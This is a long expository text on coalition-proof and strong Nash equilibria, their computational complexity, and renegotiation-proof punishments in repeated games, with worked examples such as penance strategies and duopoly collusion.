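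Suppose many drivers each choose one of the roads open to them, and no single driver noticeably affects traffic. *A Hydraulic Approach to Equilibria of Resource Selection Games* (2014) proves that if costs vary continuously with traffic, a strong equilibrium exists and every Nash equilibrium is strong.

When more traffic never makes a road faster, no group of drivers can leave a Nash equilibrium and all get faster journeys. Suppose a group did. Before the move, each driver's new road was no faster than her old one, or she would already have taken it. Every road the group now uses must therefore have lost traffic. But only members of the group could have left those roads, and each of them is still on one of those roads, so the total traffic on them cannot have fallen.

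*On Singleton Congestion Games with Resilience Against Collusion* (Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya, 2020) studies players who each look for the least crowded resource open to them. The paper proves that some outcome withstands even weak deviations, in which at least one member of a group gains and none loses. However, the guarantee covers only deviations by single players, the grand coalition of all players, and the groups in a partition fixed in advance. For example, if the players are drivers grouped by the delivery firm they work for, drivers from different firms might still gain by deviating together.

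Nessah and Tian (2009), in *On the Existence of Strong Nash Equilibria*, consider games where players choose from a continuous range, such as how much to contribute to a project. Each range must be closed and bounded so that a best choice exists. Payoffs must be continuous and concave, where concavity roughly means that extra contributions bring diminishing returns. These payoff conditions prevent sudden jumps in players' preferred choices, which could leave the game without an equilibrium.

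These conditions alone do not protect against coalitions, so Nessah and Tian add *coalition consistency*. They give each coalition weights for its members' payoffs. For any starting profile, there must be a single profile in which every coalition's part maximises its weighted total, given what outsiders do in the starting profile. If the two profiles are the same, no coalition can make all its members better off, since that would raise its weighted total.

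In one example, player 1 contributes $x_1$ and player 2 contributes $x_2$, with payoffs of $1 - x_1^2 + x_2$ and $1 - x_2^2 + x_1$. The rules require at least 1/3 from player 1 and 3/4 from player 2. Each player, choosing alone, does best by giving the minimum. The sum of their payoffs, weighted 0.6 for player 1 and 0.4 for player 2, is also highest at these contributions. The players therefore can't both gain by changing their contributions together, so the minimums form a strong equilibrium. Without the minimums, both players would give nothing, although each would gain 1/4 if both gave 1/2.

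The condition fails in a prisoner's dilemma where two players choose contributions $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 and receive payoffs $-x_1 + 2x_2$ and $-x_2 + 2x_1$. Acting alone, each player gives 0, but both do better if both give 1. No choice of weights makes the weighted total of their payoffs highest when both give 0, because raising at least one player's contribution always increases that total.

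### How hard is it to find out?

A game outside these classes may not have a strong equilibrium. As Liu and colleagues report, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2008 that deciding whether one exists is *NP-complete* for symmetric two-player games, in which both players have the same options and incentives. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes" answer, as it can check a completed sudoku. NP-complete problems are among the hardest in NP, and a fast method for solving any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

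*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, an earlier version of their work, helps explain the difficulty by turning a logical formula into a game. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the game has an equilibrium in which both players get a payoff of 1, and they cannot both get more. Otherwise, both players get 0 in the only equilibrium, although they could get 1 each by changing strategies together. So determining whether the game has a strong equilibrium also determines whether the formula can be true.

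Berthelsen and Hansen (2020) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* that the problem with three players is complete for the *existential theory of the reals*. This class includes the problem of deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. For example, $x^2 + y^2 = 3$ and $xy = 1$ have a common real solution, but none in which $x$ and $y$ are both fractions. The class contains all of NP, and a computer can solve its problems with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly not in polynomial time.

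The proof builds a game from equations. Player 1 picks an equation and a sign, while players 2 and 3 pick variables, and the probabilities of their picks serve as the variables' values. If an equation fails, player 1 can gain by picking it, so an equilibrium in which everyone gets 0 exists only if all the equations hold. Players can also opt out. If the equations have no solution, the only equilibrium is for all three to opt out and get −1. This equilibrium is not strong, because they could all get 0 by playing together.

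The result corrects an earlier claim by Nicola Gatti, Marco Rocco and Sandholm that the problem is also NP-complete for more than two players. They had found a fast way to check whether a given profile is a strong equilibrium if its probabilities are fractions. But a game's only strong equilibria may involve irrational probabilities, or fractions too long to write down in a reasonable time.

Checking also becomes hard as the number of players grows, since $n$ players can form $2^n - 1$ coalitions. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2011) shows that, for compactly described games whose players do not randomise, deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, one level above NP. Even after guessing the right strategies, one must still rule out every joint deviation.

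Worst cases can overstate how hard the problem usually is, though. For two-player games, *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* describes an algorithm that is fast on average after small random changes to the payoffs. The hard cases depend on exact coincidences among the payoffs, which these changes remove.

An approximate coalition-proof equilibrium also exists when payoffs are concave in any group of players' choices taken together and coalition size has a fixed limit, but it may be hard to find. Kapron and Samieefar (2024) show in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* that finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is the class that contains the problem of finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

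### The least unstable agreement

Liu and colleagues stop insisting that no coalition can gain and instead make the largest possible gain as small as they can. They call the result a *minimum average-strong equilibrium*. For a correlated strategy $\pi$ over combinations of actions $a$, they solve

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{S,\,t_S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[p_i(a; t_S) - p_i(a)\big].$$

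The term in brackets is player $i$'s gain when the members of coalition $S$ switch to the actions $t_S$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the lottery. The formula then averages over the coalition's members and takes the largest result across deviations. A solution is a lottery that minimizes this largest average gain, and every finite game has one.

In the game with five coins, every agreement leaves some coalition able to gain at least 5/6 of a coin per member. When the pairs' totals are added up, as in the earlier majority vote, the three pairs could take 15 coins but hold at most 10, so some pair must be at least 5/3 short, or 5/6 per member. The fair lottery over six rankings reaches this minimum. Under it, any two players can raise their combined average from 10/3 to 5. No player can gain alone, and neither can the grand coalition, which already holds all five coins.

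This makes the lottery the least unstable agreement, but it is still not self-enforcing. It would last only if something outside the game, such as a penalty or the effort of organising a joint deviation, cost the deviators more than 5/6 of a coin each.

Liu and colleagues also solve a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. In their solution, a coin toss decides who defects, so each player averages 0.5, compared with 0.2 in the only Nash equilibrium. Before the toss, a player would gain 0.1 on average by planning to defect whatever the result, and the pair would gain 0.1 each by agreeing to both cooperate. Any change that lowers one of these gains below 0.1 raises the other above 0.1. After the toss, the player told to cooperate would gain 0.2 by defecting, so she has more reason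 to break the agreement than she did before the toss.

Averaging also assumes that a coalition can share its gains. Suppose two partners have a contract worth 1 to each, and an alternative would pay the first partner 5 and the second nothing. Without side payments, the second partner would refuse to switch, so the contract could be a strong equilibrium. But the formula counts an average gain of 1.5 against the contract and may select a less secure arrangement. Using the smallest gain in each coalition would avoid this error, but Liu and colleagues prove that even approximating this version is NP-hard in small games.

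### Computing it

A linear program finds the answer directly for a small game, but it is impractical for large games because it has one variable for each combination of actions. With 50 shops that each choose among 10 prices, it would have $10^{50}$ variables.

For larger games, Liu and colleagues set up a contest between two imaginary players. A *correlator* proposes a combination of actions, and a *deviator* picks a coalition and a way for it to break the agreement. The deviator wins the coalition's average gain, and the correlator loses the same amount. In each round, both choose the best reply to everything the other has done so far, with random noise added to keep them from swinging between extremes. The mixture of all the correlator's proposals approaches the least unstable agreement. After $T$ rounds, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as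 many rounds.

Finding a best reply still means searching a vast number of combinations, unless each player's payoff depends on only a few other players. Liu and colleagues draw a graph that connects two players if both affect the payoff of some player. The graph's *treewidth* measures how far the graph is from being a tree, and is 1 for a tree with at least one connection and $N-1$ when all $N$ players are connected to one another. If the treewidth is small, the algorithm can divide the players into small overlapping groups and solve the problem one group at a time, while keeping the choices of players who belong to more than one group consistent.

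Suppose the 50 shops stand in a row, and each shop's profit depends on its own price and those of its immediate neighbours. Groups of three adjacent shops are enough, so the treewidth is 2 however long the row is. Each group has only 1,000 combinations of prices. In general, the work per group grows as $A^{w+1}$, where $A$ is the largest number of actions any player has and $w$ is the treewidth. It also grows with the number of coalitions considered, so the method is practical for large games only if the coalitions are restricted, for example to neighbouring pairs.

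Liu and colleagues show that no algorithm can do much better if the *strong exponential time hypothesis* is true, because the running time must then grow essentially as fast as $A^w$. Under this widely used conjecture, no method for solving logical formulas is substantially faster in the worst case than trying every assignment.

The proof uses the problem of colouring a map so that neighbouring regions differ. Each region has a player who chooses its colour, and each border has a player who is paid only if the regions on either side differ. Each permitted coalition consists of a border player and the players for those two regions. If a valid colouring exists, no permitted coalition can gain by deviating from it, so an algorithm that finds the least unstable agreement also finds a valid colouring. Finding that agreement is therefore hard in the same sense that colouring is known to be.

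### A one-step test of credibility

Another way to handle the difficulty is to simplify the test for deviations. An agreement is a *semi-strong equilibrium* if no group can deviate so that all its members gain and none of them would then do better by changing strategy alone. Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Strengthening Nash Equilibria*, describe this as coalition-proofness with only one level of recursion. The two tests agree for deviating pairs, but for larger groups the semi-strong test ignores the possibility that some members will later break away together.

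More deviations count as credible under this test, so fewer agreements pass it. In the earlier game of A, B and C, the coalition-proof outcome (A2, B2, C2) is not semi-strong, because the joint move to (A1, B1, C1) counts as credible when breaking it takes two players. That game has no semi-strong equilibrium.

Geffner and Tennenholtz therefore ask what happens if a designer can add actions to the game. In their example, three pirates share 300 coins and each can cooperate or defect. If exactly two defect, they take 150 each and leave the third with nothing. Otherwise each pirate gets 100. Cooperation by all three is a Nash equilibrium, but any two pirates can credibly plan to defect together.

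Now each pirate can also betray. If one pirate betrays while another defects and the third cooperates, the betrayer takes all 300 coins. If two betray each other, the third pirate takes them all. Two pirates can no longer trust a plan to defect together, since either could get 300 coins instead of 150 by betraying the other. Cooperation by all three is now semi-strong, even if nobody betrays anyone.

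Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can protect any Nash equilibrium in this way if the game's payoffs are bounded. If the players have no private information, the designer can also make the protected equilibrium at least as good for everyone as any other equilibrium of the enlarged game. The new actions can achieve this by destroying better equilibria. In the stag hunt, a designer who wanted both hunters to catch hares could pay 10 to anyone who reported a partner for hunting stag, and punish the partner. Hunting stag together would then no longer be an equilibrium, because each hunter would get 10 for reporting the other but only 9 for a share of the stag.

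## What changes when the agreement is carried out in stages?

In the games so far, everyone moves once and talks only beforehand. Most agreements last longer. Two firms that divide a market can meet again after the first year. If one of them has cheated by then, they have to decide whether to carry out the punishment they planned.

Bernheim and colleagues proposed *perfectly coalition-proof equilibrium* for such cases, which applies the test of coalition-proofness at every stage. The original recursion starts with one player and adds players. The new one starts with one player and one stage, and adds both. Suppose we already know which plans pass the test in every smaller game, meaning one with fewer players or fewer stages and no more of either. In a game with $n$ players and $t$ stages, a plan is perfectly self-enforcing if

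- for every coalition $S$ other than the grand coalition, the strategies of $S$ pass the test in the game its members play while everyone else keeps to the plan, and
- after every history, including those that would never occur under the plan, the rest of the plan passes the test in the rest of the game.

A perfectly self-enforcing plan is perfectly coalition-proof if no other perfectly self-enforcing plan gives every player more.

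### A punishment that both players would drop

Suppose two players first play the prisoner's dilemma. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. In a second stage, each picks X or Y. They get 3 each if both pick X, 1 each if both pick Y, and nothing if they differ. Payoffs from the two stages count equally. The players agree to cooperate and then pick X, but to pick Y if either of them has defected.

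This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because a defector gains 1 in the first stage but loses 2 in the second, and a player who expects the other to pick Y does best to pick Y too. If neither defects, each gets 5 in total. After a defection, though, Y would give them 1 each and X would give them 3 each, so if they can talk at that point they will pick X. A player who foresees this defects and expects 3 + 3 = 6. The second stage now brings each player 3 whatever happens in the first, so both defect and each gets only 3 in total.

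Ray (2006), in lecture notes titled *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, describes a similar game and observes that the better agreement might hold if the players could talk at the start but not afterwards. Peleg (1992), in *On Perfectly Coalition-proof Nash Equilibria*, doubts that this is possible in practice. Players facing several equilibria need to communicate to choose one, and nothing can then prevent coalitions from coordinating too. The players would not need to communicate if they all followed a theory that selects one equilibrium in every game, but Peleg thinks this works only in principle.

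### A punishment that someone wants

In a modified second stage, X gives the first player 4 and the second player 1, while Y gives them 1 and 4. If nobody defects, the players toss a coin between X and Y, so each expects 2.5. If one player defects, the players choose the option that gives the defector 1 and the other player 4.

A defector gains 1 in the first stage and loses 1.5 in the second. He would like to renegotiate, but his partner already gets the highest payoff available in the second stage and has no reason to agree, so the threat survives. Each player expects 4.5 from the plan, and no other plan could give both of them more, because their combined payoff over the two stages is at most 4 + 5 = 9. If the players discount the second stage by a factor δ, the plan still deters defection as long as δ is at least 2/3.

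The players must toss the coin after the first stage. If they tossed it beforehand, the loser would expect a payoff of 1 in the second stage whatever he did in the first, so he would defect.

Renegotiation can also undo a threat that some players make against another. One of Bernheim and Whinston's applications concerns established firms that want to keep a newcomer out of their market. In a simple version, two established firms earn 5 each if the newcomer stays out. If it enters and both fight it, they earn 1 each and the newcomer loses 1. If both tolerate it, they earn 3 each and the newcomer earns 1. If only one fights, both established firms earn nothing.

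Fighting is a Nash equilibrium once the newcomer has entered, so the threat to fight is subgame-perfect, and it would keep the newcomer out. But if the newcomer did enter, the two established firms would agree to tolerate it. The newcomer expects this, so it enters, and the established firms earn 3 each instead of 5.

### Blaming one player for what a group did

A joint deviation needs the consent of every member of the deviating group, so a punishment only has to deter one of them. A *scapegoat strategy* holds a single player accountable for the actions of a group.

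Suppose three shops agree to close on Sundays. The payoffs are the same as for the three partners who could stay in their firm or leave: each shop gets 2 if all close, while two that open together get 3 each and leave the third with nothing. No shop gains by opening alone. Afterwards, the shops must all agree on which of them gets the street's rubbish bins outside its door. That shop gets 1 and the others get 4 each, but if they fail to agree, nobody gets anything.

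If all three shops close on Sunday, they draw lots for the bins, so each expects 3. If two open, the one that comes first in the alphabet has to take the bins. That shop would gain 1 from opening on Sunday but lose 2 from taking the bins, so it refuses to join the other in opening. The shops would not reopen the decision about the bins afterwards, because the other two already get 4 each.

Drawing lots between the two offenders would be a mistake. Each would then expect 2.5 from the second stage instead of 3, and that loss is too small to outweigh the gain of 1 on Sunday. The scheme also fails if the shops can pay each other. The offender who escapes the bins gains 2 overall and the scapegoat loses 1, so if the first paid the second 1.5, both would be better off opening.

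Stages also give coalitions new ways to deviate. Checking deviations that last one stage is normally enough to test a plan against lone deviators, but Xue (1996), in *Coalitional Stability in Strategic Situations*, shows that it is not enough for groups. In a game based on his example, two players each get 0 in every stage under the agreement. By deviating together, they can get 9 for one of them and 0 for the other. The player who gets 0 has no reason to join a deviation that lasts one stage, but both gain if they take turns getting the 9.

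### Working back from a known end

If two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, both defect in every round. They defect in the last round because there is no later round in which to punish them. Their choices in the second-to-last round therefore can't affect the last, so they defect in that round too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

In *Finitely Repeated Games*, however, Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved a folk theorem for other games with a known end. Under weak conditions, a long enough game has subgame-perfect equilibria with average payoffs close to any that the folk theorem allows when play never ends. The players need something to threaten each other with near the end, such as a good and a bad equilibrium for each player when the game is played once.

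*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) argues that this threat matters more than whether the game ever ends. It considers an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the discount factor falls towards 1/2 over time. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a player who cooperates while the other defects gets −3. At a discount factor of 1/2, permanent cooperation is worth 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4. If a lone defector gets 5, defecting is eventually worth more than cooperating, so cooperation fails in the distant future and the failure spreads back to the first period. If a lone defector gets 4, the discount factor always stays just high enough to deter defection, and sufficiently patient players can sustain the full range of outcomes.

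These results assume that players carry out any subgame-perfect punishment. If they can renegotiate, they can no longer threaten each other with an equilibrium that is bad for both. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) shows that as the number of rounds grows, the average payoffs that survive renegotiation approach either a single point or a connected part of the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates. In the prisoner's dilemma, they stay at the single point (0, 0), although (2, 2) is available.

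Cooperation can also start and stop over time. In an example from Ray's notes, a lender charges interest and chooses which of two projects the borrower must invest in. The lender earns the same interest from either, but the borrower does better with one. A borrower who defaults pays a fixed penalty.

Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent and the penalty is \$110. In the last period, the lender can safely lend \$100, because the borrower then owes exactly \$110. The good project earns the borrower 75 per cent, or \$75, and the bad one earns him 20 per cent, or \$20. In the period before, the lender can therefore threaten to impose the bad project after a default, which would cost the borrower \$55. The lender can then safely lend \$150 in that earlier period, because the borrower owes \$165, the sum of the penalty and the \$55.

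The threat survives renegotiation only because the lender is indifferent between the projects. If the borrower could offer even a small payment for the better project, both would gain by dropping the punishment.

Now suppose the bad project can absorb at most \$120. In the second-to-last period, imposing it would mean lending \$120 instead of \$150, and the lender would lose interest on the other \$30. Both sides would rather go ahead with the good project, so the lender has no credible threat one period earlier and can lend only \$100. But the bad project can absorb a \$100 loan, so the threat is credible again for the period before that, and the lender can lend \$150.

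The loans, counted back from the end, are \$100, \$150, \$100, \$150 and so on. Ray calls the low points "periodic breakdowns" of cooperation. They are part of the agreed path and occur without any default. If the bad project could absorb \$160, the loan would rise twice before it fell back.

### Leaving when one's turn comes

So far the players have had no outside enforcer. Timing also matters if a coalition can bind its members but each player can still leave when her turn comes. The *subgame-perfect core* consists of the payoffs that no coalition can improve on for its members in any subgame, whereas the ordinary core requires this only at the start of the game.

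In a short version of the centipede game, Ann moves first. She can stop the game, which gives her 1 and Bob 0, or pass. Bob can then stop, which gives Ann 0 and himself 3, or pass, which gives them 2 each. They can also make side payments. At the start, Ann can guarantee herself 1 by stopping, and Bob can't guarantee himself anything, so an even division of the 4 they can make together is in the core. But once Ann has passed, Bob can take 3 by stopping, so he would leave any agreement that gave him less. The only division in the core at both points gives Ann 1 and Bob 3.

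### When there is no last stage

The recursion works backwards from the end of the game, so it cannot start in an infinitely repeated game, which has no end. The game that remains after the first period is the same as the original, so the players cannot work out which agreements are credible today without already knowing the answer to the same question for tomorrow. Vartiainen (2011) argues that the lack of a final step also explains why static concepts such as the core have difficulty with coalitions that keep forming and re-forming.

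Solving the game for a finite number of periods and letting that number grow can fail as a way to analyze an infinite horizon. In the lending example, the first loan is \$150 if the number of periods is even and \$100 if it is odd, however long the game is. The average loan approaches \$125, but the size of the first loan never converges. For the prisoner's dilemma, the method gives permanent defection and so misses the cooperation that an infinite horizon makes possible.

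Another approach is to require players to ignore earlier rounds of bargaining. Moldovanu (1992), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*, studies bargaining that can continue indefinitely. One player proposes a coalition and a division, the members respond in turn, and anyone who refuses makes the next proposal. An agreement binds the coalition's members once they have all accepted it. A player's response may depend only on the current offer and on who has already backed it.

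If the core is empty, only two of the three players can reach an agreement, and each gets an amount that does not depend on which pair forms. For the two factories and the laundry, these amounts are the standard terms of \$5,000, \$10,000 and \$26,000 from Chander's solution. Ignoring history suits bargaining over a single deal, but it could not keep a cartel together, because the members could never punish a cheater.

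Greenberg (1989), in *Deriving strong and coalition-proof nash equilibria from an abstract system*, defined coalition-proofness without needing a starting point. The definition treats agreements and deviations as entries in one large system. One entry upsets another if a coalition would move from the second to the first. The strong equilibria correspond to the core of the system, the entries that nothing upsets. The coalition-proof equilibria come from its stable set, whose entries upset everything outside the set but not one another. This condition applies to the whole set at once, so it can also be stated for infinite games.

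A set that meets the condition may not exist. Suppose two players each name a number below 1 and get that number if they match, and nothing otherwise. Every match is a Nash equilibrium, but a higher match is always better for both players, so none is coalition-proof. There is no stable set either. It could contain only one match, since a higher match upsets a lower one, but that match would not upset the higher ones outside the set, as stability requires. Kahn and Mookherjee (1992), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, apply coalition-proofness and stable sets to infinite games of this kind. Here "infinite" refers to the number of strategies, not the length of play, though infinitely repeated games are infinite in both senses.

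Geir Asheim extended perfectly coalition-proof equilibrium to an infinite horizon in 1988, and Xue uses one of Asheim's later examples to show what can go wrong. Two players with a discount factor of 1/2 can coordinate on payoffs of (3, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) or (0, 0) in each period. Only (0, 0) is an equilibrium when the game is played once. From any of the other three, a player can gain 1 by cheating, which leaves the other player with −5.

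Suppose two players agree on (3, 3) forever. If the first player cheats, they play (1, 2) once and then return to (3, 3). The cheater gets 4, then 1, then 3 in every later period, for an average of 3, so he gains nothing. But both players would rather skip the punishment, and if they do, the cheater averages 3.5.

The only plan that is safe from such renegotiation is (0, 0) for ever, so a stable set could contain nothing else. For that set to be stable, (0, 0) for ever would have to give someone a reason to abandon (3, 3) for ever. It doesn't, because the two players together prefer 3 to 0, and a player who cheated once and then got 0 for ever would average only 2. So no stable set exists if the same set has to apply after every history. Asheim found that stable sets exist again if the set may vary with history, but permanent repetition of any of the four outcomes can then count as stable.

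Weak renegotiation-proofness avoids the problem by comparing a plan only with its own continuations. Perfect coalitional equilibrium avoids it by requiring that no coalition can profitably block the plan at any history. Xue instead drops the assumption that a cheater can count on renegotiation, because if his partner forgave him, they would return to the agreement he had just broken, and he could break it again. Xue assumes that a deviating coalition relies only on what its own members can do and fears the worst subgame-perfect outcome that could follow. In the example, (3, 3) for ever is then the only stable agreement. This result depends on the cheater's pessimism, since after a single offence his partner would still be better off forgiving him.

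## Which punishments survive if everyone can renegotiate?

An agreement for a repeated game has gentler and harsher parts, and the harsher ones apply after someone has cheated. If both players would do better in a gentle part than in a harsh one, they can agree to return to the gentle part as if nobody had cheated. Farrell and Maskin base their first definition on this possibility. A *continuation* of an agreement is what it prescribes from some date onwards, after a particular history. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of its continuations Pareto-dominates another. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently arrived at the same condition in a paper also published in 1989, and called it internal consistency.

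Grim punishment in the prisoner's dilemma fails the test because both players prefer permanent cooperation to permanent defection. An agreement to defect forever from the start passes because it has only one continuation. Repeating any Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, whatever the players have done before, passes for the same reason, so every repeated game has a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. The test is weak because it compares an agreement's continuations only with each other, and both players may still prefer a different agreement.

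### A penance that works

In early notes for their work, Farrell and Maskin claimed that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could not be renegotiation-proof. Eric van Damme showed that it can be. The solution is a punishment that benefits the victim of the defection, who then has no reason to agree to drop it.

Both players start by cooperating. If one of them cheats, he does penance for one period, in which he cooperates while the other player defects. He gets −1 and she gets 3, and then both go back to cooperating. If he defects during his penance, the penance starts again. If she fails to defect, she is treated as the offender and does penance next.

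A player who cheats gains 1 now, because he gets 3 instead of 2. In the next period he loses 3, because he gets −1 instead of 2. Cheating therefore does not pay if

$$1 \le 3\delta, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

He must also be willing to do the penance. If he does it, he gets −1 once and 2 in every later period, an average of $-(1-\delta) + 2\delta = 3\delta - 1$. If he refuses, he gets 0 now, because both players defect, and faces the same penance one period later, so his average is $\delta(3\delta - 1)$. He prefers to get it over with if

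$$3\delta - 1 \ge \delta(3\delta - 1), \quad \text{or} \quad (1-\delta)(3\delta-1) \ge 0,$$

which again requires δ to be at least 1/3.

The victim gets 3 once and then 2 in every period, which averages $3 - \delta$, more than the 2 she would get by forgiving him. At δ = 0.9, for example, the penance gives the offender an average of 1.7 and the victim 2.1. He would like to skip it, but she would lose 0.1 by agreeing. She also has no reason to cooperate unilaterally during his penance, because she would get 2 instead of 3 and then have to do penance herself.

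No continuation of this plan dominates another, since the offender is worse off during the penance and the victim is better off. Every continuation is also *Pareto-efficient*, because nothing else in the game is better for both players. Compared with mutual cooperation, the penance takes 3 from the offender to give the victim 1. Without side payments, no other arrangement gives a player more than 2 while taking less from the other player for each unit gained.

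The penance works for exactly the same discount factors as grim punishment, so the possibility of renegotiation doesn't make cooperation harder to sustain here. Farrell and Maskin point out that this is unusual. In the prisoner's dilemma, the punisher can hold the other player to the minimum he can guarantee himself while getting the best payoff in the game. In most games, punishing someone that severely also hurts the punisher.

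### The general conditions

Farrell and Maskin's Theorem 1 says which average payoffs two patient players can sustain. Take a target $(v_1, v_2)$ that is feasible and gives each player more than the minimum the other can hold him to. For each player $i$, we need a pair of actions $a^i$ that serves as his punishment. Write $g_j(a^i)$ for what the other player, $j$, earns while punishing him, and $c_i(a^i)$ for the most that $i$ could earn in one period by cheating on his own punishment. The target is weakly renegotiation-proof for every δ close enough to 1 if

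$$c_i(a^i) < v_i \quad \text{and} \quad g_j(a^i) \ge v_j \qquad \text{for } i = 1, 2 \text{ and } j \ne i.$$

The first condition ensures that an offender does worse than usual even if he resists his punishment. The second ensures that the punisher does at least as well as usual, so she does not want to call the punishment off. Both conditions hold in the prisoner's dilemma with a target of 2 for each player, since $c_i$ is 0 and $g_j$ is 3.

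The construction generalises the penance. After player $i$ cheats, the players use $a^i$ for a fixed number of periods and then return to normal. If he cheats again, the count restarts. If the punisher cheats, his punishment ends and hers begins. The punishment must be long enough to outweigh the largest gain from cheating, but short enough that the offender's average payoff from accepting it exceeds $c_i(a^i)$, or he would rather resist for ever. As the punishment runs, his continuation payoff rises towards $v_i$ and hers falls towards $v_j$, so no stage dominates another.

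The conditions are also close to necessary. In any weakly renegotiation-proof agreement, the worst continuation for player 1 gives him no more than $v_1$, so it must give player 2 at least $v_2$, or both would want to restart the agreement. Player 1 must also be unable to gain by cheating at the start of this continuation, because nothing worse can happen to him afterwards. Farrell and Maskin show that the continuation's first moves satisfy both conditions, except that the first condition may hold with equality.

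The original proof has a gap. If no single pair of actions yields the target, the players have to reach it by varying their actions over time, and they can't do this in any way they like. Two players could average about 1.5 each by getting 2 in most weeks and 0 in every fourth week, but just before a bad week both would want to skip it. The ups and downs of one player must therefore offset those of the other. Farrell and Maskin claimed that players who randomise independently can always find actions that do this in combination with one of the given punishments. Günther (2017), in *A Note on “Renegotiation in Repeated Games”*, gives a counterexample with this game:

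| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Down** | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |

The target payoffs are 2.5 for the row player and 1 for the column player. Players who randomise independently will sometimes end up in one of the two cells where both get nothing, so they cannot achieve the payoffs that the proof needs. In this game, choosing a different punishment would fix the proof, but some larger games have no such punishment.

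Günther's working paper repaired the proof under the original conditions. The published correction, *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019), uses slightly more demanding conditions, so it is safer to rely on that narrower version. The penance does not depend on either proof, because mutual cooperation is a single pair of actions and we checked the incentives directly.

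### What colluding firms can threaten

The theorem rules out more outcomes when punishing is costly. Suppose two firms with no production costs choose how much to produce, and the price is 2 minus their total output. Their combined profit is highest, at 1, when they produce 1 in total. Without renegotiation, patient firms could divide this profit in any way that gives each a share.

If the two firms split the profit equally, they also have an easy punishment. The offender produces nothing while the other firm produces 1 and takes the whole profit. The offender could resist by producing 1/2, but it would then earn only 1/4, less than the 1/2 it usually earns.

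If firm 1's share is only 0.05, a threat to hold it to 1/4 is useless. To hold it to 0.05, firm 2 would have to produce about 1.55 units. It would then earn about 0.69 instead of its usual 0.95, so it would rather forgive firm 1. Farrell and Maskin calculate that an agreement to share the full profit is weakly renegotiation-proof only if each firm gets more than 1/9 of it. If the punishments must also be Pareto-efficient, each firm needs more than 1/4.

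Punishments are harder to sustain when firms compete on price. The cheaper firm gets all the customers, so if the punisher makes a profit at a known price, the offender can charge slightly less and earn almost as much. If prices can vary by any amount and firms do not randomise, the only weakly renegotiation-proof outcome is zero profit for both. Farrell and Maskin avoid this by having the punisher pick its price at random, so that the offender cannot be sure of undercutting it. Each firm then needs at least about 0.318 of the monopoly profit for the agreement to be weakly renegotiation-proof.

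This solution assumes that firms can see afterwards how a rival randomised, as well as the price it charged. Farrell and Maskin thought the assumption was not strictly necessary. Safronov and Strulovici (2018), in *Contestable Norms*, disagree, and report a game in which no efficient weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium survives without the assumption. A player randomises willingly only if she is indifferent between her options, so later play has to compensate her for picking the less attractive one. One of the continuations that do this may then dominate another.

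The zero-profit result is also less robust than it looks. *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies* (Andersson and Wengström, 2007) shows that if prices come in discrete steps, weak renegotiation-proofness does not rule out any relevant outcome. For example, suppose prices move in steps of 0.01 and the firms normally charge 1 and earn 0.5 each. After an offence, the other firm serves the whole market for two periods at a price of 0.30, earning 0.51 per period. The offender could undercut it at 0.29, but would earn only 0.4959, slightly less than its usual 0.5. That difference is just enough to sustain the punishment, and therefore collusion, but only if the firms are extremely patient (δ of at least about 0.996).

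In some games, even very patient players have no weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that is Pareto-efficient. One example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0 and both get 0 for a tie. The players could average 1/2 each by taking turns to win. But any way of playing that limits what one player can get limits the other at least as much, so a punishment can never leave the victim better off than the offender. The only weakly renegotiation-proof outcome is for both to choose each move with equal probability every time, which gives them 1/3 each. Such games are rare. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that almost every finite two-player game has a Pareto-efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if the players are sufficiently patient.

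### When a different agreement is better for both

Farrell and Maskin's second definition also compares different agreements. An equilibrium is *strongly renegotiation-proof* if it is weakly renegotiation-proof and no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium dominates any of its continuations. The penance plan meets this definition because no outcome in the game dominates any of its continuations. Permanent defection fails when δ is at least 1/3, because the players could switch to the penance plan.

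A punishment can pass the stronger test without being efficient. In one of Farrell and Maskin's examples, two firms choose between high, low and dirty advertising. If both choose high, each earns 1. If one chooses high and the other low, the high advertiser earns 3 and the low advertiser earns nothing. If one chooses dirty and the other high, the dirty advertiser turns its rival's high profile against it, earning 2 while the rival loses 2. If neither chooses high, neither earns anything.

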